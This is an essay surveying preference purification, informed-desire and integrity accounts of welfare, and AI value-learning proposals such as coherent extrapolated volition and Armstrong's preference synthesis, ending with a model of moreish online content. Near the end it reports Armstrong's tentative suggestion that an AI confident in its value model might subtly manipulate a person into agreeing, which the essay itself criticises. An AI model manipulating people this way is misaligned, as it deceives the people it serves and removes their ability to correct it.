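Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies to a different part of Rosati's case. Rosati claims that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motives, and so can't properly address what kind of person she should be, because her ideals may conflict with those motives. Beaulieu counts the person's ideals among her motives. This helps only if the person would still hold those ideals once fully informed, and she might not.

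The thirsty man has good reason to accept what he would choose if he were informed, because he wants to live and can see why poison matters. He would have less reason to accept a choice that depended on changes in his character and that nobody could explain to him as he is now.

### Looking for the preference behind a mistake

Behavioural economists usually start from inconsistent choices. Many of them treat the inconsistency as a sign of mistakes and try to reconstruct the preferences the person would have acted on if she had reasoned correctly. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. Someone who always buys the same bottled water, not knowing that it contains lead, chooses consistently, but full information would still change her preference.

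Correcting for ignorance and correcting for error often overlap. In an example from Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, a cafeteria director knows that customers tend to take whatever is displayed most prominently. She has to put something at the front, so Sunstein and Thaler think she should choose the display that makes customers better off by their own judgement. By this they mean what people would choose if they had full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* classes their view as a variant of the informed-desire account and objects that preferences this idealised can't guide a planner in practice.

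Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed a more practical method for a physician who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to a survey. The physician fits a model that allows for biases, such as giving losses extra weight. She then removes the biases from the model and uses what is left to choose the treatment.

In one experiment, students who had been given a coffee mug would sell it for a median of $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Both figures fit a mug worth $3.12 if losing a mug counts about 2.3 times as much as gaining one. An analyst who removes the extra weight on losses will report $3.12, which assumes that the sellers' figure is the mistaken one. But as Infante and colleagues point out, the students' answers don't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

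They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. If two energy suppliers sell the same product, a customer who picks the dearer tariff has presumably got it wrong. Here the prices provide an objective ranking. Nothing similar ranks a mug against money or cake against fruit, so their objection to purification concerns choices of this second sort:

1. The cafeteria director can use customers' hidden preferences to choose a display only if those preferences don't themselves vary with the display.
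2. The preferences are supposed to be the customers' own judgements, so they can't inherit their consistency from an objective measure of what is good for people.
3. Each customer must therefore be capable of some kind of reasoning that, without errors, would produce consistent preferences.
4. Psychology gives no evidence of such a capacity.
5. So there is no good reason to assume that the director has consistent preferences to recover.

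Infante and colleagues call the supposed reasoner an inner rational agent. They consider whether it could be the deliberate system 2, whose rewards Peysakhovich treated as a person's true utility. But system 2 evolved later than the automatic system 1 and seems mainly to help it with difficult problems, so we can't assume it could produce a complete set of preferences by itself.

### An error-free choice between cake and fruit

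Infante and colleagues use a thought experiment to test whether removing errors would reveal a preference. Joe, an ordinary man, takes cake or fruit, whichever is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake.

If these facts, together with what Joe cares about, made one option better, SuperReasoner would choose it wherever it was placed. But there may be no correct rate at which to trade enjoyment against health. SuperReasoner would then have no preference between cake and fruit, though he would still feel drawn to whichever was at the front. Infante and colleagues see no principle of sound reasoning that taking it would violate.

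Thoma takes seriously the suggestion that a rational person must pick one and stick to it, because people with inconsistent preferences may be open to exploitation. But if SuperReasoner has to choose arbitrarily, the director can't work out which he would pick. Even if she could, his arbitrary choice wouldn't make cake or fruit better for Joe.

People do sometimes correct their own preferences. Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, considered two choices:

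- $500,000 for certain, or a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing;
- an 11 per cent chance of $500,000, or a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000.

Like many people, he preferred the certain $500,000 in the first and the chance of $2,500,000 in the second. According to expected utility theory, which values a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, these preferences conflict. If nothing has a utility of 0, the first requires

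0.11 · u($500,000) > 0.10 · u($2,500,000),

and the second requires the opposite.

Savage redescribed the gambles as lotteries with 100 numbered tickets. Both choices then depended on whether he would give up $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. He found that he wouldn't, so he reversed his second preference and said he had corrected an error.

Infante and colleagues don't object to Savage reversing his second choice, but they deny that doing so uncovers the one correct answer. Savage considered a third choice and trusted his inclination about it more than his inclinations about the first two. If he had instead trusted his inclination about the second, he could have reversed the first and been just as consistent.

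They would also let the physician make her patient's answers consistent because her method requires it, as long as she doesn't claim to have found his real preferences. They call this regularisation. Beck (2022) objects in *The Econ within or the Econ above?* that imposing the planner's standards on someone's preferences seriously weakens those preferences as evidence of that person's welfare.

### Purification without an inner agent

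Hausman replied that purification doesn't need an inner rational agent. In his example, which Beck recounts, a woman generally cares about her health but sometimes goes on sugar binges, which she immediately regrets. Hausman thinks these facts, and the common knowledge that binges are unhealthy, are enough to conclude that she would prefer fruit to cake if she were rational, without any theory of how her mind produces preferences.

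Beck turns this reply into a definition. A person is structurally rational if her beliefs, intentions and preferences fit together, however she came by them. Her purified preferences are those she would have if she were structurally rational but otherwise as close as possible to how she actually is. The woman in Hausman's example intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit, and believes that the choice is up to her, yet she intends to eat cake. The conflict would disappear if she intended to eat fruit instead.

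This definition meets the objection about the inner rational agent because it concerns how her attitudes fit together, not a hidden process that produces them. It doesn't guarantee a single answer, since she would also be consistent if she kept the intention to eat cake and gave up the intention to stay healthy. Beck suspects that this would create conflicts elsewhere in her life. If several repairs are still equally close, he would break the tie with widely shared beliefs about welfare, such as the belief that health is usually good for people.

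The tie-breaker is less convincing for Joe, since we know only that he takes what is at the front. Making him prefer cake everywhere seems as small a change as making him prefer fruit everywhere. The director would therefore give him fruit because it is good for most people, which she knew before she watched him choose. Beck does limit the tie-breaker's role. If Joe were structurally rational and still preferred cake, his preference would normally outweigh the general belief about health.

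Beck answers the worry about authority by treating purified preferences as evidence of a person's welfare rather than as what her welfare consists in, so it doesn't matter that she doesn't actually have them. This requires the further principle that if purified preferences are a good guide to the welfare of the version of her who has them, they are also a good guide to her own. He finds the principle plausible but admits that it needs more testing.

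Thoma concedes most of what Infante and colleagues say about complete hidden orderings, but suggests looking instead at a person's more basic desires about features of the options, such as taste, price and healthiness. People form preferences from these desires when they have to choose, and they can do it badly. A vegetarian with a sweet tooth might pass over a mince pie for a worse dessert because she doesn't know it contains no meat. Correcting her mistake helps satisfy desires she already has, so it doesn't rely on an inner rational agent or on the wishes of an idealised stranger.

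A person's desires may be too vague to rank two tasty snacks when one is cheap and unhealthy and the other is expensive and healthy. If the person's choice depends on how the snacks are displayed and there is no clear evidence of a mistake, Thoma would leave the two unranked, as Bernheim and Rangel do. Thoma therefore answers the objection by giving up the claim that there is always a preference to recover. She also acknowledges that overriding someone's choice of means is still paternalism, even if it serves that person's own ends.

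Fumagalli defends the informed-preference view by making it less demanding. He distinguishes ideal preferences, which a person would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive ability, from informed preferences, which she can form using accurate information and considered judgement. He thinks the objections of Rosati, Loeb and Sobel apply only to ideal preferences. This seems right for most everyday choices, since a person can make an informed choice of lunch without appreciating every possible life. It is less clear for a choice between the village and the city, where the most important information may be what each life is like.

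Like Beck, Fumagalli places conditions on the preferences themselves, such as transitivity, and makes no claim about the process behind them. He cites experiments in which people revised intransitive choices once they noticed the intransitivity, which suggests that they accept the standard themselves. But these conditions don't help with Joe, who knows what cake and fruit are and can see both. Fumagalli concedes that widespread inconsistency may prevent an analyst from reconstructing a person's informed preferences. In milder cases, he thinks the analyst can often at least put limits on how much an option is worth to that person.

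### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI alignment, proposed a version of the informed-preference view, called coherent extrapolated volition, as a goal for a very powerful AI. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, and would act where people's extrapolated wishes agreed. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so the AI should conclude that Fred's volition is to have box B.

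Fred's case is as easy as the poisoned glass, because he could confirm the correction by looking in the box. Yudkowsky expected harder cases. He used "distance" for how hard it would be for a person today to understand her extrapolated wishes, "muddle" for contradictions within those wishes, and "spread" for uncertainty about how the extrapolation would turn out.

Rosati's objection is somewhat weaker for an AI, which could model many versions of a person, each living a different life, so no single mind would have to appreciate every life. But the AI would still need a way to compare the versions' verdicts, since the one living in a village and the one living in a city might each recommend her own life.

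Grüne-Yanoff's objection applies when the extrapolated person is very different from the actual one. Yudkowsky partly addresses it by having the AI extrapolate towards the people we wish we were, so that a person's own ideals influence how she changes. But a long series of changes, each welcome to her at the time, could still produce someone whose wishes she would reject today.

Coherent extrapolated volition doesn't require an inner rational agent, because the extrapolated wishes need not exist in anyone yet, but it does require the extrapolation to have a definite result. Savage could have resolved his conflict either way, depending on which inclination he trusted, so an AI extrapolating his wishes might get different results if it presented the same facts in a different order. The AI would also have to distinguish a person's values from her errors before it could correct the errors, and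 Armstrong and Mindermann showed that her behaviour alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to act only on wishes with little muddle or spread. If Joe's extrapolated wishes about cake and fruit had too much of either, the AI would have no grounds for rearranging the counter. That restraint works when doing nothing doesn't influence a person's choice, but in the cafeteria some food is always at the front, and Joe will take whichever food that is.

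## Rebuilding an ordering around core preferences

Grüne-Yanoff bases a person's good on wishes she already has, whereas full-information accounts base it on the wishes of someone better informed. On his integrity account, a helper keeps the preferences that connect with much else the person cares about, drops conflicting ones that connect with little, and builds a consistent ordering from those that remain. He proposes this because he thinks the earlier proposals leave a certain kind of helper with a paradox.

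### The soft paternalist's paradox

A paternalist interferes with someone's choices for her own good. Behavioural research on people's mistakes has given paternalists new arguments for kinds of interference they call soft, weak, libertarian or asymmetric. According to Grüne-Yanoff, these kinds differ from other paternalism in how their defenders describe people's good. A soft paternalist wants to help a person by her own standards, and doesn't claim to know better than she does what makes a life go well.

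But consider why he thinks she needs help:

1. He points to evidence that her preferences conflict.
2. He wants to do what is best for her according to her preferences.
3. Since they conflict, some of them favour his plan and others oppose it.

When a person's choices are inconsistent, someone who wants to help her has a reason to step in, but he can't judge what is better for her by her own preferences, as he meant to. If her preferences were consistent, he could use them, but he would have little reason to interfere unless she had her facts wrong.

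He could avoid the problem by using a standard of his own, such as her life expectancy, but that is ordinary paternalism. It also conflicts with the internalist intuition, because ten extra years of life in a monastery may not benefit someone who could never come to care about anything that happens there.

The intuition allows something to be good for her even if she doesn't already want it. Noggle (1999), in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, gives the example of Dave, an unhappy loner who has never thought of getting a cat but would want one if he knew what good company cats are. He could learn this and still be Dave. The intuition excludes a supposed good that he could care about only by becoming somebody else. So the soft paternalist needs to remove the conflict in a way that leaves her recognisably the same person.

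### Integrity and the web of preferences

"Integrity" here is used in the sense of the philosopher Bernard Williams, which has little to do with honesty. Williams argued that some projects give a person's life its point. In his best-known example, George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, is offered work on chemical weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, a keener chemist will take the job and do more harm. A utilitarian would tell George to accept. Williams thought this advice treats George's deepest commitments as one more item to be traded off, and so cuts him off from his own actions.

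Under Noggle's test, a change preserves a person's integrity if and only if it preserves the concerns and attitudes that make up her self. He imagines two men he could conceivably become, a monk and a neo-Nazi. Either might have his body and memories, but he would be extremely distressed to learn that he was going to become the neo-Nazi, and he sees no reason to treat that man's desires as a guide to what is good for him now.

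Noggle borrows W. V. Quine's picture of a person's beliefs as a web to separate the concerns that make up a self from those that don't. Logic and simple arithmetic are near the centre, and beliefs such as "the shop shuts at six" are at the edge. Someone who finds the shop open at seven gives up her belief about closing time. She could keep it by concluding that clocks don't work or that she is dreaming, but she would then have to change many other beliefs. Noggle adds desires to the web. Religious and political convictions can be almost as central as arithmetic, because people organise their lives around them.

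He uses the web to limit how far an observer may correct for someone's ignorance. The correction can go only as far as she could change and still be herself. Grüne-Yanoff uses the web to decide which of two conflicting preferences should give way. A preference's centrality is how connected it is to the person's other preferences, and a core preference is one with many connections.

How central a preference is differs from how strong it is. A smoker's craving after dinner may be stronger than anything else she feels that day, yet have hardly any connection with her work, her friends or her plans. Her preference for telling the truth may never feel like a craving, but it affects how she deals with nearly everyone.

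### The five steps

The procedure for rebuilding an ordering has five steps:

1. List the preferences she holds, including those that conflict.
2. Measure how central each one is.
3. List the possible revisions, meaning the sets of preferences she could give up to make the rest consistent.
4. Rank the revisions by how much they change, with a central preference counting for more than a peripheral one, and choose the smallest change.
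5. If some options are still unranked, derive the missing comparisons from her more central preferences.

There is also a rule about when to stop. If no core preference bears on the conflict, the helper should not intervene.

The calculation is similar to the fewest-changes repair of choice data, but it weights each preference by its centrality instead of by the number of choices supporting it. Consider again the person whose choices among A, B and C formed a cycle. Dropping C over A, which she had chosen only once, left the ordering A, B, C. Now suppose that her preference for A over B has a centrality of 2, B over C has 1, and C over A has 6. The revision that gives up the least centrality drops B over C. By the fifth step, C must then rank above B, because C ranks above A and A above B. The ordering is now C, A, B, with C first because the revision kept C over A, the preference with the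 fewest choices behind it.

That could be right. People seldom get to act on some of their most important preferences, but they make minor choices, such as which sandwich to eat, every day.

### The cyclist's helmet

Grüne-Yanoff's example is a cyclist who wants to wear a helmet to be safe but also wants to go without one to look fashionable. Grüne-Yanoff gives no formula for centrality, so the numbers and details here are invented.

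Suppose her caution is linked to five other preferences: wearing a seat belt, keeping some savings, testing the smoke alarm, being vaccinated and not swimming alone. Her interest in fashion is linked to two, expensive haircuts and a new coat every winter. Each of her preferences about the helmet has the same centrality as the concern behind it, and the loss from a revision is the total centrality of the preferences she gives up.

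| Revision | Cost |
|---|---|
| Give up rejecting the helmet | 2 |
| Give up wanting to wear it | 5 |
| Give up both | 7 |

The helper drops her rejection of the helmet, for a penalty of 2. He concludes only that fashion shouldn't decide this question, not that she has no real interest in it, so he can still use it to decide others. If she has never compared a black helmet with an equally safe white one, he can rank them by fashion because they don't differ in safety. If a thinner helmet looks better but protects her less, he ranks the sturdier one higher based on her caution.

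The same procedure can give a different answer for a different cyclist. A fashion model's interest in clothes might be linked to her job, her friends, the city she lives in and what she reads. The revision that changes her preferences least could then leave her riding without a helmet. A method that favored helmets for every cyclist, whatever she cared about, would be the ordinary paternalism that a soft paternalist is trying to avoid, though a doctor might find the model's result absurd.

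The stopping rule also requires someone to decide how central a preference must be before a helper may act on it. Suppose a man takes whichever of two helmets hangs nearer the door, and his only related preference is a mild liking for blue. That liking has a centrality above zero, but it is hardly a core preference. A low threshold would let the helper interfere in almost anything.

### Why she might accept the result

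There is a case for giving the rebuilt ordering authority over her. The ordering consists of preferences she already has and comparisons that follow from them, so the helper isn't importing the wishes of an idealised stranger. It keeps the concerns she organises her life around, so she can care about it, as the internalist intuition requires. It also changes her preferences no more than necessary, where the size of a change depends on how much it would disturb her other preferences.

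None of this would persuade a cyclist who simply wants to ride without a helmet. The rejected preference was also hers, so its origin can't be what disqualifies it. Appealing to her core preferences is better because it gives her a reason she can recognise, that she takes care everywhere else and this is the same kind of risk.

But cycling may be the one place where she is tired of being careful. A person can be cautious about money, fire and disease and still want to spend an hour a day not being careful. If so, her choice is an exception, not an inconsistency, and the helper should not have corrected it. He can't tell an exception from a lapse by counting links, because both have few, but he could ask her.

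More generally, a unified self may not always be the right goal. Cottingham argues in *Integrity and Fragmentation* that a compartmentalised life is always unstable, because unresolved conflicts may derail a person's plans. That is a good reason for the cyclist to settle the matter before she is next late for work, but a weaker one for a woman torn between caring for her father and moving abroad for a job she has always wanted. She may see clearly that both matter and that she can't have both, and she would hardly have more integrity if she stopped caring about the one she gave up.

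### Counting connections

The helmet verdict depended on treating fashion as one preference with two connections. Suppose a more thorough observer replaces "fashion" on the list with eight separate preferences, about coats, shoes, hats, colours, fabrics, haircuts, bags and glasses. All of them favour riding without a helmet. Rejecting the helmet now has eight connections, while wanting to wear it still has five. The smallest revision is now to give up wanting to wear it, which breaks five connections instead of eight.

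The cyclist hasn't changed, only the observer's list, so the verdict depends on how finely he happened to describe her. He could reverse it again by splitting caution into twenty items on the list.

I think the most promising reply is that eight preferences that stand or fall together shouldn't count as eight.

 If she would lose all of them on the day she stopped caring how she looked, they amount to one concern with eight names. Statisticians use a common formula for this kind of overlap: m items with an average correlation of ρ carry about as much information as

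m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose the five preferences linked to caution have a correlation of 0.2, so that they count as 2.8.

| Correlation among the eight clothing preferences | They count as | Cheapest revision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | Give up wearing the helmet |
| 0.2 | 3.3 | Give up wearing the helmet |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | Give up rejecting it |
| 1 | 1.0 | Give up rejecting it |

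The verdict changes at a correlation of about 0.27. Accounting for correlation removes the worst of the arbitrariness, because listing the same concern under another name no longer gives it more weight. The observer can also investigate the correlations, by watching over several years whether her tastes in shoes and coats come and go together, or by asking whether she would still want the coat if nobody ever saw her in it. But he needs far more data than a list of preferences, and near the threshold, small errors in the correlations would determine whether she wears a helmet.

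With the overlap removed, he still has to choose how to measure centrality. Suppose one of fashion's two original links is to her friendships, because she and her friends met through clothes, and friendship is linked to ten further preferences. If he counts only direct links, caution leads by 5 to 2. If he counts everything within two steps, fashion leads by 12 to 5, assuming caution's five links go no further. The wider count seems closer to what the web was meant to capture, but it may exaggerate fashion's importance, since she probably won't lose her friends by wearing a helmet.

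### Cores that formed under pressure

Suppose a woman grew up in a family where daughters obey. Her preference for doing what her father wants is linked to what she wears, whom she sees, how she spends money and where she lives. She would also like to study engineering, but that preference is linked to almost nothing, because nobody let her build a life around it. If the less central preference has to go, she gives up studying engineering.

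A helper might reply that obedience isn't her real preference. If she obeys only because she fears what her father would do, her real preference is to avoid punishment, and many of those links would disappear without the threat. He can check by asking what she would choose if her father could never find out. This reply works for coercion but fails if she has come to believe in obedience and would defend it calmly to anyone.

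The meaning of integrity matters for that case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies two intuitions in ordinary talk about integrity. One is that it is mainly a formal relation between the parts of oneself. The other is that it is connected with acting morally, which limits what a person of integrity can be like. The five steps use only the formal relation, so a committed neo-Nazi or the obedient daughter could complete them with their convictions intact.

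A defender can accept this and reply that the account describes what is good for someone by her own standards, not what anyone should help her do. That is a fair reply about the neo-Nazi, whose victims have claims of their own, but it is less satisfying about the daughter, because she is the one who loses. It is probably safest for a helper to use the account to rule out interventions but not to justify them. He shouldn't push her into engineering against everything she cares about, but he also shouldn't hide the application form because of her centrality scores.

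### Values that start at the edge

New values begin with few connections to a person's other preferences. Suppose a woman's preference for eating meat is linked to six others, including her preferences for her family's Sunday lunches and for the restaurant where she meets her brother. She reads about farming, decides to stop eating meat, and then wavers for a month. Her new preference has one link, so an observer who ran the procedure during that month would keep her old preference over the new one.

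If she has simply changed her mind, he shouldn't run the procedure, because she stands by the later choice and there is no conflict to repair. While she is still wavering, there is a conflict, and he might find that her new preference comes from an older one. If she has always hated cruelty, and this is linked to seven other preferences, vegetarianism inherits a centrality of 7 and outranks eating meat, which has a centrality of 6. In many apparent conversions, a person is working out what she was already committed to.

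Noggle's future monk, by contrast, would be replacing the present philosopher's commitments rather than working them out. Noggle treats such a decision as one about what person to be, and distinguishes it from the question of what makes life go well for the person one is. This seems right, and it means that a helper can't use the integrity account to advise on a conversion. The helper would also have to recognise a conversion early, when it may look exactly like a whim.

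### When a bias looks like a core

If the observer infers preferences from choices, a bias that affects many choices will look like a core preference. Suppose a man eats cake, stays up late, spends his wages on the day he gets them, skips the gym and puts off his tax return. The observer records a preference for having pleasant things now and links it to all five choices. He has also heard the man mention two plans, to run a race and to sleep more. Present bias outscores the plans 5 to 2, the same score as caution against fashion, so the observer discards the plans.

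He can avoid this by counting preferences as connected only when one is a reason for another. The man's five indulgences have a common cause, but none is a reason for any other. Wanting cake now, for example, gives him no reason to leave his tax return until Friday. His plans do support each other, since he wants the sleep partly for the running. Under this stricter rule, the indulgences have no connections and the plans survive.

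This is a good repair, and it fits the idea of a self better than a count of habits would. But the observer can't infer the man's reasons from his behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann's result about rewards applies here too, because any pattern of choices is compatible with any account of what supports what unless the observer assumes something about how the man thinks. The observer will probably have to rely on what the man tells him. But Cottingham warns that self-awareness is itself a complex process of discovery, so people may not know their own core preferences very well.

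People can give reasons for some distortions. A very anxious cyclist may wear a helmet, refuse to fly, avoid crowds and keep her children indoors, and she can explain each choice by the danger she sees everywhere. Her caution would have very high centrality. The helper can correct her false beliefs about the risks before he measures anything, and if her fear then goes away, it came from those beliefs. If she knows the figures and is still afraid, the procedure will keep her fear as a core preference.

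### Later work and models of preference change

The 2009 account seems to have had no direct follow-up. In later work with the psychologist Ralph Hertwig, Grüne-Yanoff compared nudges, which steer people's choices, with "boosts", which improve their ability to choose. A boost such as teaching the cyclist to read accident statistics doesn't require knowing whether caution or fashion is closer to her core.

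Beck's idea of purified preferences is the closest to the integrity account, since it also depends on finding the smallest repair to a person's inconsistent preferences. But when several repairs are equally small, Beck uses common beliefs about welfare to choose between them, whereas under the integrity account the helper would leave the person alone.

Both proposals assume that the web does not change while the helper consults it. That is reasonable for a reminder by the front door. But if a city replaces half its roads with cycle paths, people's jobs, friends, clothes and habits may all change, and so may the connections in the web. The project might conflict with the web as it was before the change but fit the web as it is afterwards.

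Formal models of preference change can make the procedure more exact. They use ideas from the theory of belief revision, which describes how someone can make room for a new belief by giving up the least entrenched ones. Sven Ove Hansson adapted the theory to preferences. Roughly, the revised set of preferences must include the new one, be consistent, and otherwise differ as little as possible from the old set.

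This sharpens the third step. A revision belongs on the list only if restoring any preference the person gave up would bring the conflict back. Giving up both helmet preferences, which scored 7, therefore drops off the list. Belief revision also suggests a cautious way to handle two equally good revisions, which is to keep only the preferences that survive in both. If caution and fashion had each scored 5, the cyclist would keep neither helmet preference, and the helper would have no grounds for interfering.

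The models take entrenchment as an input rather than deriving it. Someone who disagrees about how central fashion is to the cyclist can enter a different number and get a different ordering of the cyclist's preferences.

### Armstrong's synthesis of partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong and Mindermann had shown that behaviour alone can't reveal a reward. In June 2019 Armstrong published a research agenda for getting round that result. He wanted to combine everything a person cares about at a given time into one utility function, U_H. He gave the agenda at least a 10 per cent chance of leading to safe AI and a 95 per cent chance of producing ideas that would help other methods.

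Armstrong builds the ordering from partial preferences. A partial preference exists in a person's mental model of a situation and compares two possibilities that differ in only one respect. "I wish I was rich" is one. *Partial preferences and models* gives another example, in which someone pictures a monster with teeth behind her and prefers running to walking. These preferences are features of her thinking, not her behaviour, so the impossibility result doesn't cover them. Armstrong acknowledges that he chose to assume they count as what she values.

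The synthesis goes roughly like this:

1. Find her partial preferences and how intense each one is, using short hypothetical questions that don't lead her towards an answer. The intensity is the preference's weight.
2. Work out what the symbols in her mental models refer to.
3. Group similar preferences, and extend each group to situations she has never considered. Preferences about extreme or unfamiliar situations get less weight.
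4. Put the groups on a common scale and add them up.
5. Use her meta-preferences, which are preferences about her preferences, to raise or lower the weights of the others.
6. Check the result for disasters that she would recognise as such.

*Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* summarises Armstrong's process as sorting preferences by level and combining them from the top down, so that each level can change how the next one is handled. Meta-preferences resemble Frankfurt's second-order volitions but have no automatic authority, so a vague wish to be more principled need not override a strong love for a particular person.

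Armstrong separates identity preferences, which concern the kind of person someone is, from preferences about the world. For example, he wants to understand black holes himself, which is different from wanting somebody to understand them. He thinks identity preferences are fragile and suggests combining them using a smoothed minimum instead of a sum, so that a large gain in one can't easily make up for the loss of another.

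### Bleggs and rubes

In *Full toy model for preference learning*, Armstrong applies the method to a robot that sorts red cubes (rubes) and blue eggs (bleggs) into bins. The robot prefers a rube in the rube bin to one in the blegg bin with a weight of 20. It also prefers a rube in the rube bin to one on the floor, and one on the floor to one in the blegg bin, each with a weight of 12. These weights are inconsistent, because the last two add up to 24 rather than 20. Fitting values to all three gives +10.46 for the right bin and −10.46 for the wrong one, a gap of about 21. The weights for bleggs are each 3 lower, and the fit gives 8.60.

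The robot also has weak preferences, with weights of 2 and 1, about the conveyor belt that brings the objects in. One of its two meta-preferences, with a weight of 2, is that only the bins should matter, and this removes the belt preferences. The other, with a weight of 1, is that rubes and bleggs should count equally. It lowers each rube weight by 1, to 19, 11 and 11, and raises each blegg weight by 1, to 18, 10 and 10. If this meta-preference had a weight of 1.5, the rube and blegg weights would be equal.

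The robot dislikes bleggs moving along the belt but has no preference between a blegg on the belt and one anywhere else. To fill this gap, the method sets the average value of each category to zero, which gives bleggs at the start of the belt a positive value that nothing in the robot's preferences supports. Grüne-Yanoff's fifth step would fill such a gap only from a more central preference, and Bernheim and Rangel would leave it open. The robot happened to have a meta-preference that later hid the problem, but a person might not.

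The example also includes a time inconsistency. In advance, the robot doesn't care whether it or a second robot puts the objects away, but once work has begun, it wants to have done at least as much as the other one. Armstrong's method follows whichever view the robot's meta-preferences favour, and the robot in the example wants its expected future view to count. If there is no relevant meta-preference, he says, the designer just needs a default, which alone would settle the case of the woman who plans to eat fruit but eats cake.

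### Intensity against connection

Armstrong weighs preferences by how intense they are, and Grüne-Yanoff weighs them by how connected they are. Their methods can give different answers about the helmet. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that wearing any helmet is worth 4 to the cyclist for the sake of caution. For the sake of her appearance, riding bareheaded is worth 6, a stylish helmet 4 and a plain one 0. She also wishes she cared less about her looks, and this meta-preference has a weight of 3, which is enough to halve the appearance values.

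| Option | Caution | Looks | Total | Total after the meta-preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No helmet | 0 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Plain helmet | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Stylish helmet | 4 | 4 | 8 | 6 |

If the shop sells only plain helmets, adding up intensities leaves her without one until the meta-preference is included, whereas the integrity account has her wearing one from the start. If the stylish helmet is available, both methods choose it. Armstrong expects this to be common, since he thinks preferences are rarely completely opposed and a weighted sum will produce the compromise by itself. His example is an altruist with murderous tendencies, who could do charity work and play aggressive games online.

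Adding up the intensities of a person's preferences is a better guide when the result can partly satisfy each preference than when she has to choose between them, because a craving can be intense and pointless. The smoker's craving after dinner would count heavily in Armstrong's sum, and only a meta-preference could reduce its weight.

Splitting fashion into eight preferences could distort the results of both methods. Armstrong's grouping step, like the correction for correlated tastes, is meant to stop duplicates from adding up. He expects standard machine learning to do the grouping, but a program can group the same preferences in several ways. He suggests that the person's own ideas could supply the labels, such as her view of which of her preferences are biases. Two cyclists with the same tastes would then get different utility functions if only one of them regarded her vanity as a bias.

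### What the agenda leaves unsolved

Extending a preference to unfamiliar situations is difficult. *Toy model piece #4* considers worlds that differ in kind and in population: an idyllic village, a human population confined to Earth, and a civilisation spread across the stars. Someone may prefer more people, other things being equal, but a village with a trillion people would no longer be a village, so other things can't always be equal. It is also unclear how to extend a preference for happy minds to physical systems when nobody can tell whether they have minds. Armstrong accepts that machine learning can't do this yet, and assigns the problem to the step that works out what the person's symbols mean. By the time of the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he was working on how an AI could extend concepts sensibly to new situations.

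Armstrong's method also doesn't handle preferences that refer to themselves. Each meta-preference may apply only to preferences below it, which rules out loops, but people do hold views such as "simple principles should count for less", which is itself a simple principle. Armstrong also has no settled way to allow for moral growth. He wants a utility function partly because it stays fixed, but many people would feel that losing any chance to change meant losing themselves.

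*Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* compares its view of the project to the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's observation that general methods with plenty of computing power tend to beat methods built by hand. Armstrong's levels and categories are built by hand. He defends them by saying that the synthesis can be carried out in many ways, and he hopes these will all avoid disaster even if they disagree on details. That is plausible for disasters, but whether the cyclist should wear a helmet is a detail, so different versions of the synthesis could disagree about it.

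The difficulty most relevant to both accounts is that people tend to reject values that someone else assigns to them. Armstrong expects that almost anyone told "this is what you really prefer" will answer no. He suggests involving the person in the construction, with the AI proposing a first version and refining it with her. He also tentatively suggests that an AI confident that its version was safe might subtly manipulate her into agreeing.

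Manipulating the cyclist into agreeing would defeat the purpose, because the helper could no longer learn from her answer whether he was right. If she hears that her caution outranks her interest in fashion and still refuses the helmet, he has learned something about how central that refusal is, and he should go back to the second step and measure again.

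## Learning from ratings and use when people disagree with themselves

A helper who knows the cyclist can ask her whether he has understood her. Companies that run video sites and chatbots have millions of users and seldom ask them, mostly inferring what they want from what they watch, click and rate. This gives the companies far more data than any laboratory has, but nearly all of it comes from people in the middle of using the product. If people want something different at other times, the data will hardly show it.

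### The host and the potato chips

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, imagine a party guest who has eaten nearly all the potato chips in front of her. Her host could conclude that she loves them and refill the bowl, but she may be hoping he will move it. An online platform is in the host's position. The model assumes that the company wants only to make its users happy, so any harm comes from misreading them.

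A user looks at one item after another. As in Peysakhovich's model of the dieter, she has an impulsive system 1 and a forward-looking system 2. If an item appeals to system 1, she goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to stop. If it doesn't, system 2 decides. System 2 also decides whether she opens the platform at all. Three quantities determine what happens:

- the value of the content, v̄/W, where v̄ is what an average item is worth to system 2 and W is what she could get from spending the same time elsewhere;
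- its span, q, the probability after each item that she still wants more by system 2's standard;
- its moreishness, p, the probability that an item appeals to system 1 and keeps her there regardless.

By system 2's standard she wants 1/(1 − q) items on average, and gains v̄ − W from each. After that she stays for another p/(1 − p) items on average because of system 1, and loses W on each. A visit is therefore worth

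(v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p),

and she uses the platform only if this is not negative. Her sessions last 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p) items on average.

Suppose W is 1, an average item is worth 2 and q is 0.8, so she wants five items. The company then picks increasingly moreish items of the same value.

| Moreishness | Items per visit | What a visit is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | +5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | +4 |
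| 0.75 | 8 | +2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | None: she stays away | A visit would be worth −4 |

If the company measures only session length, each of the first three changes looks like an improvement, and then she suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the longest sessions are worth nothing to the user. They think this may explain why people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

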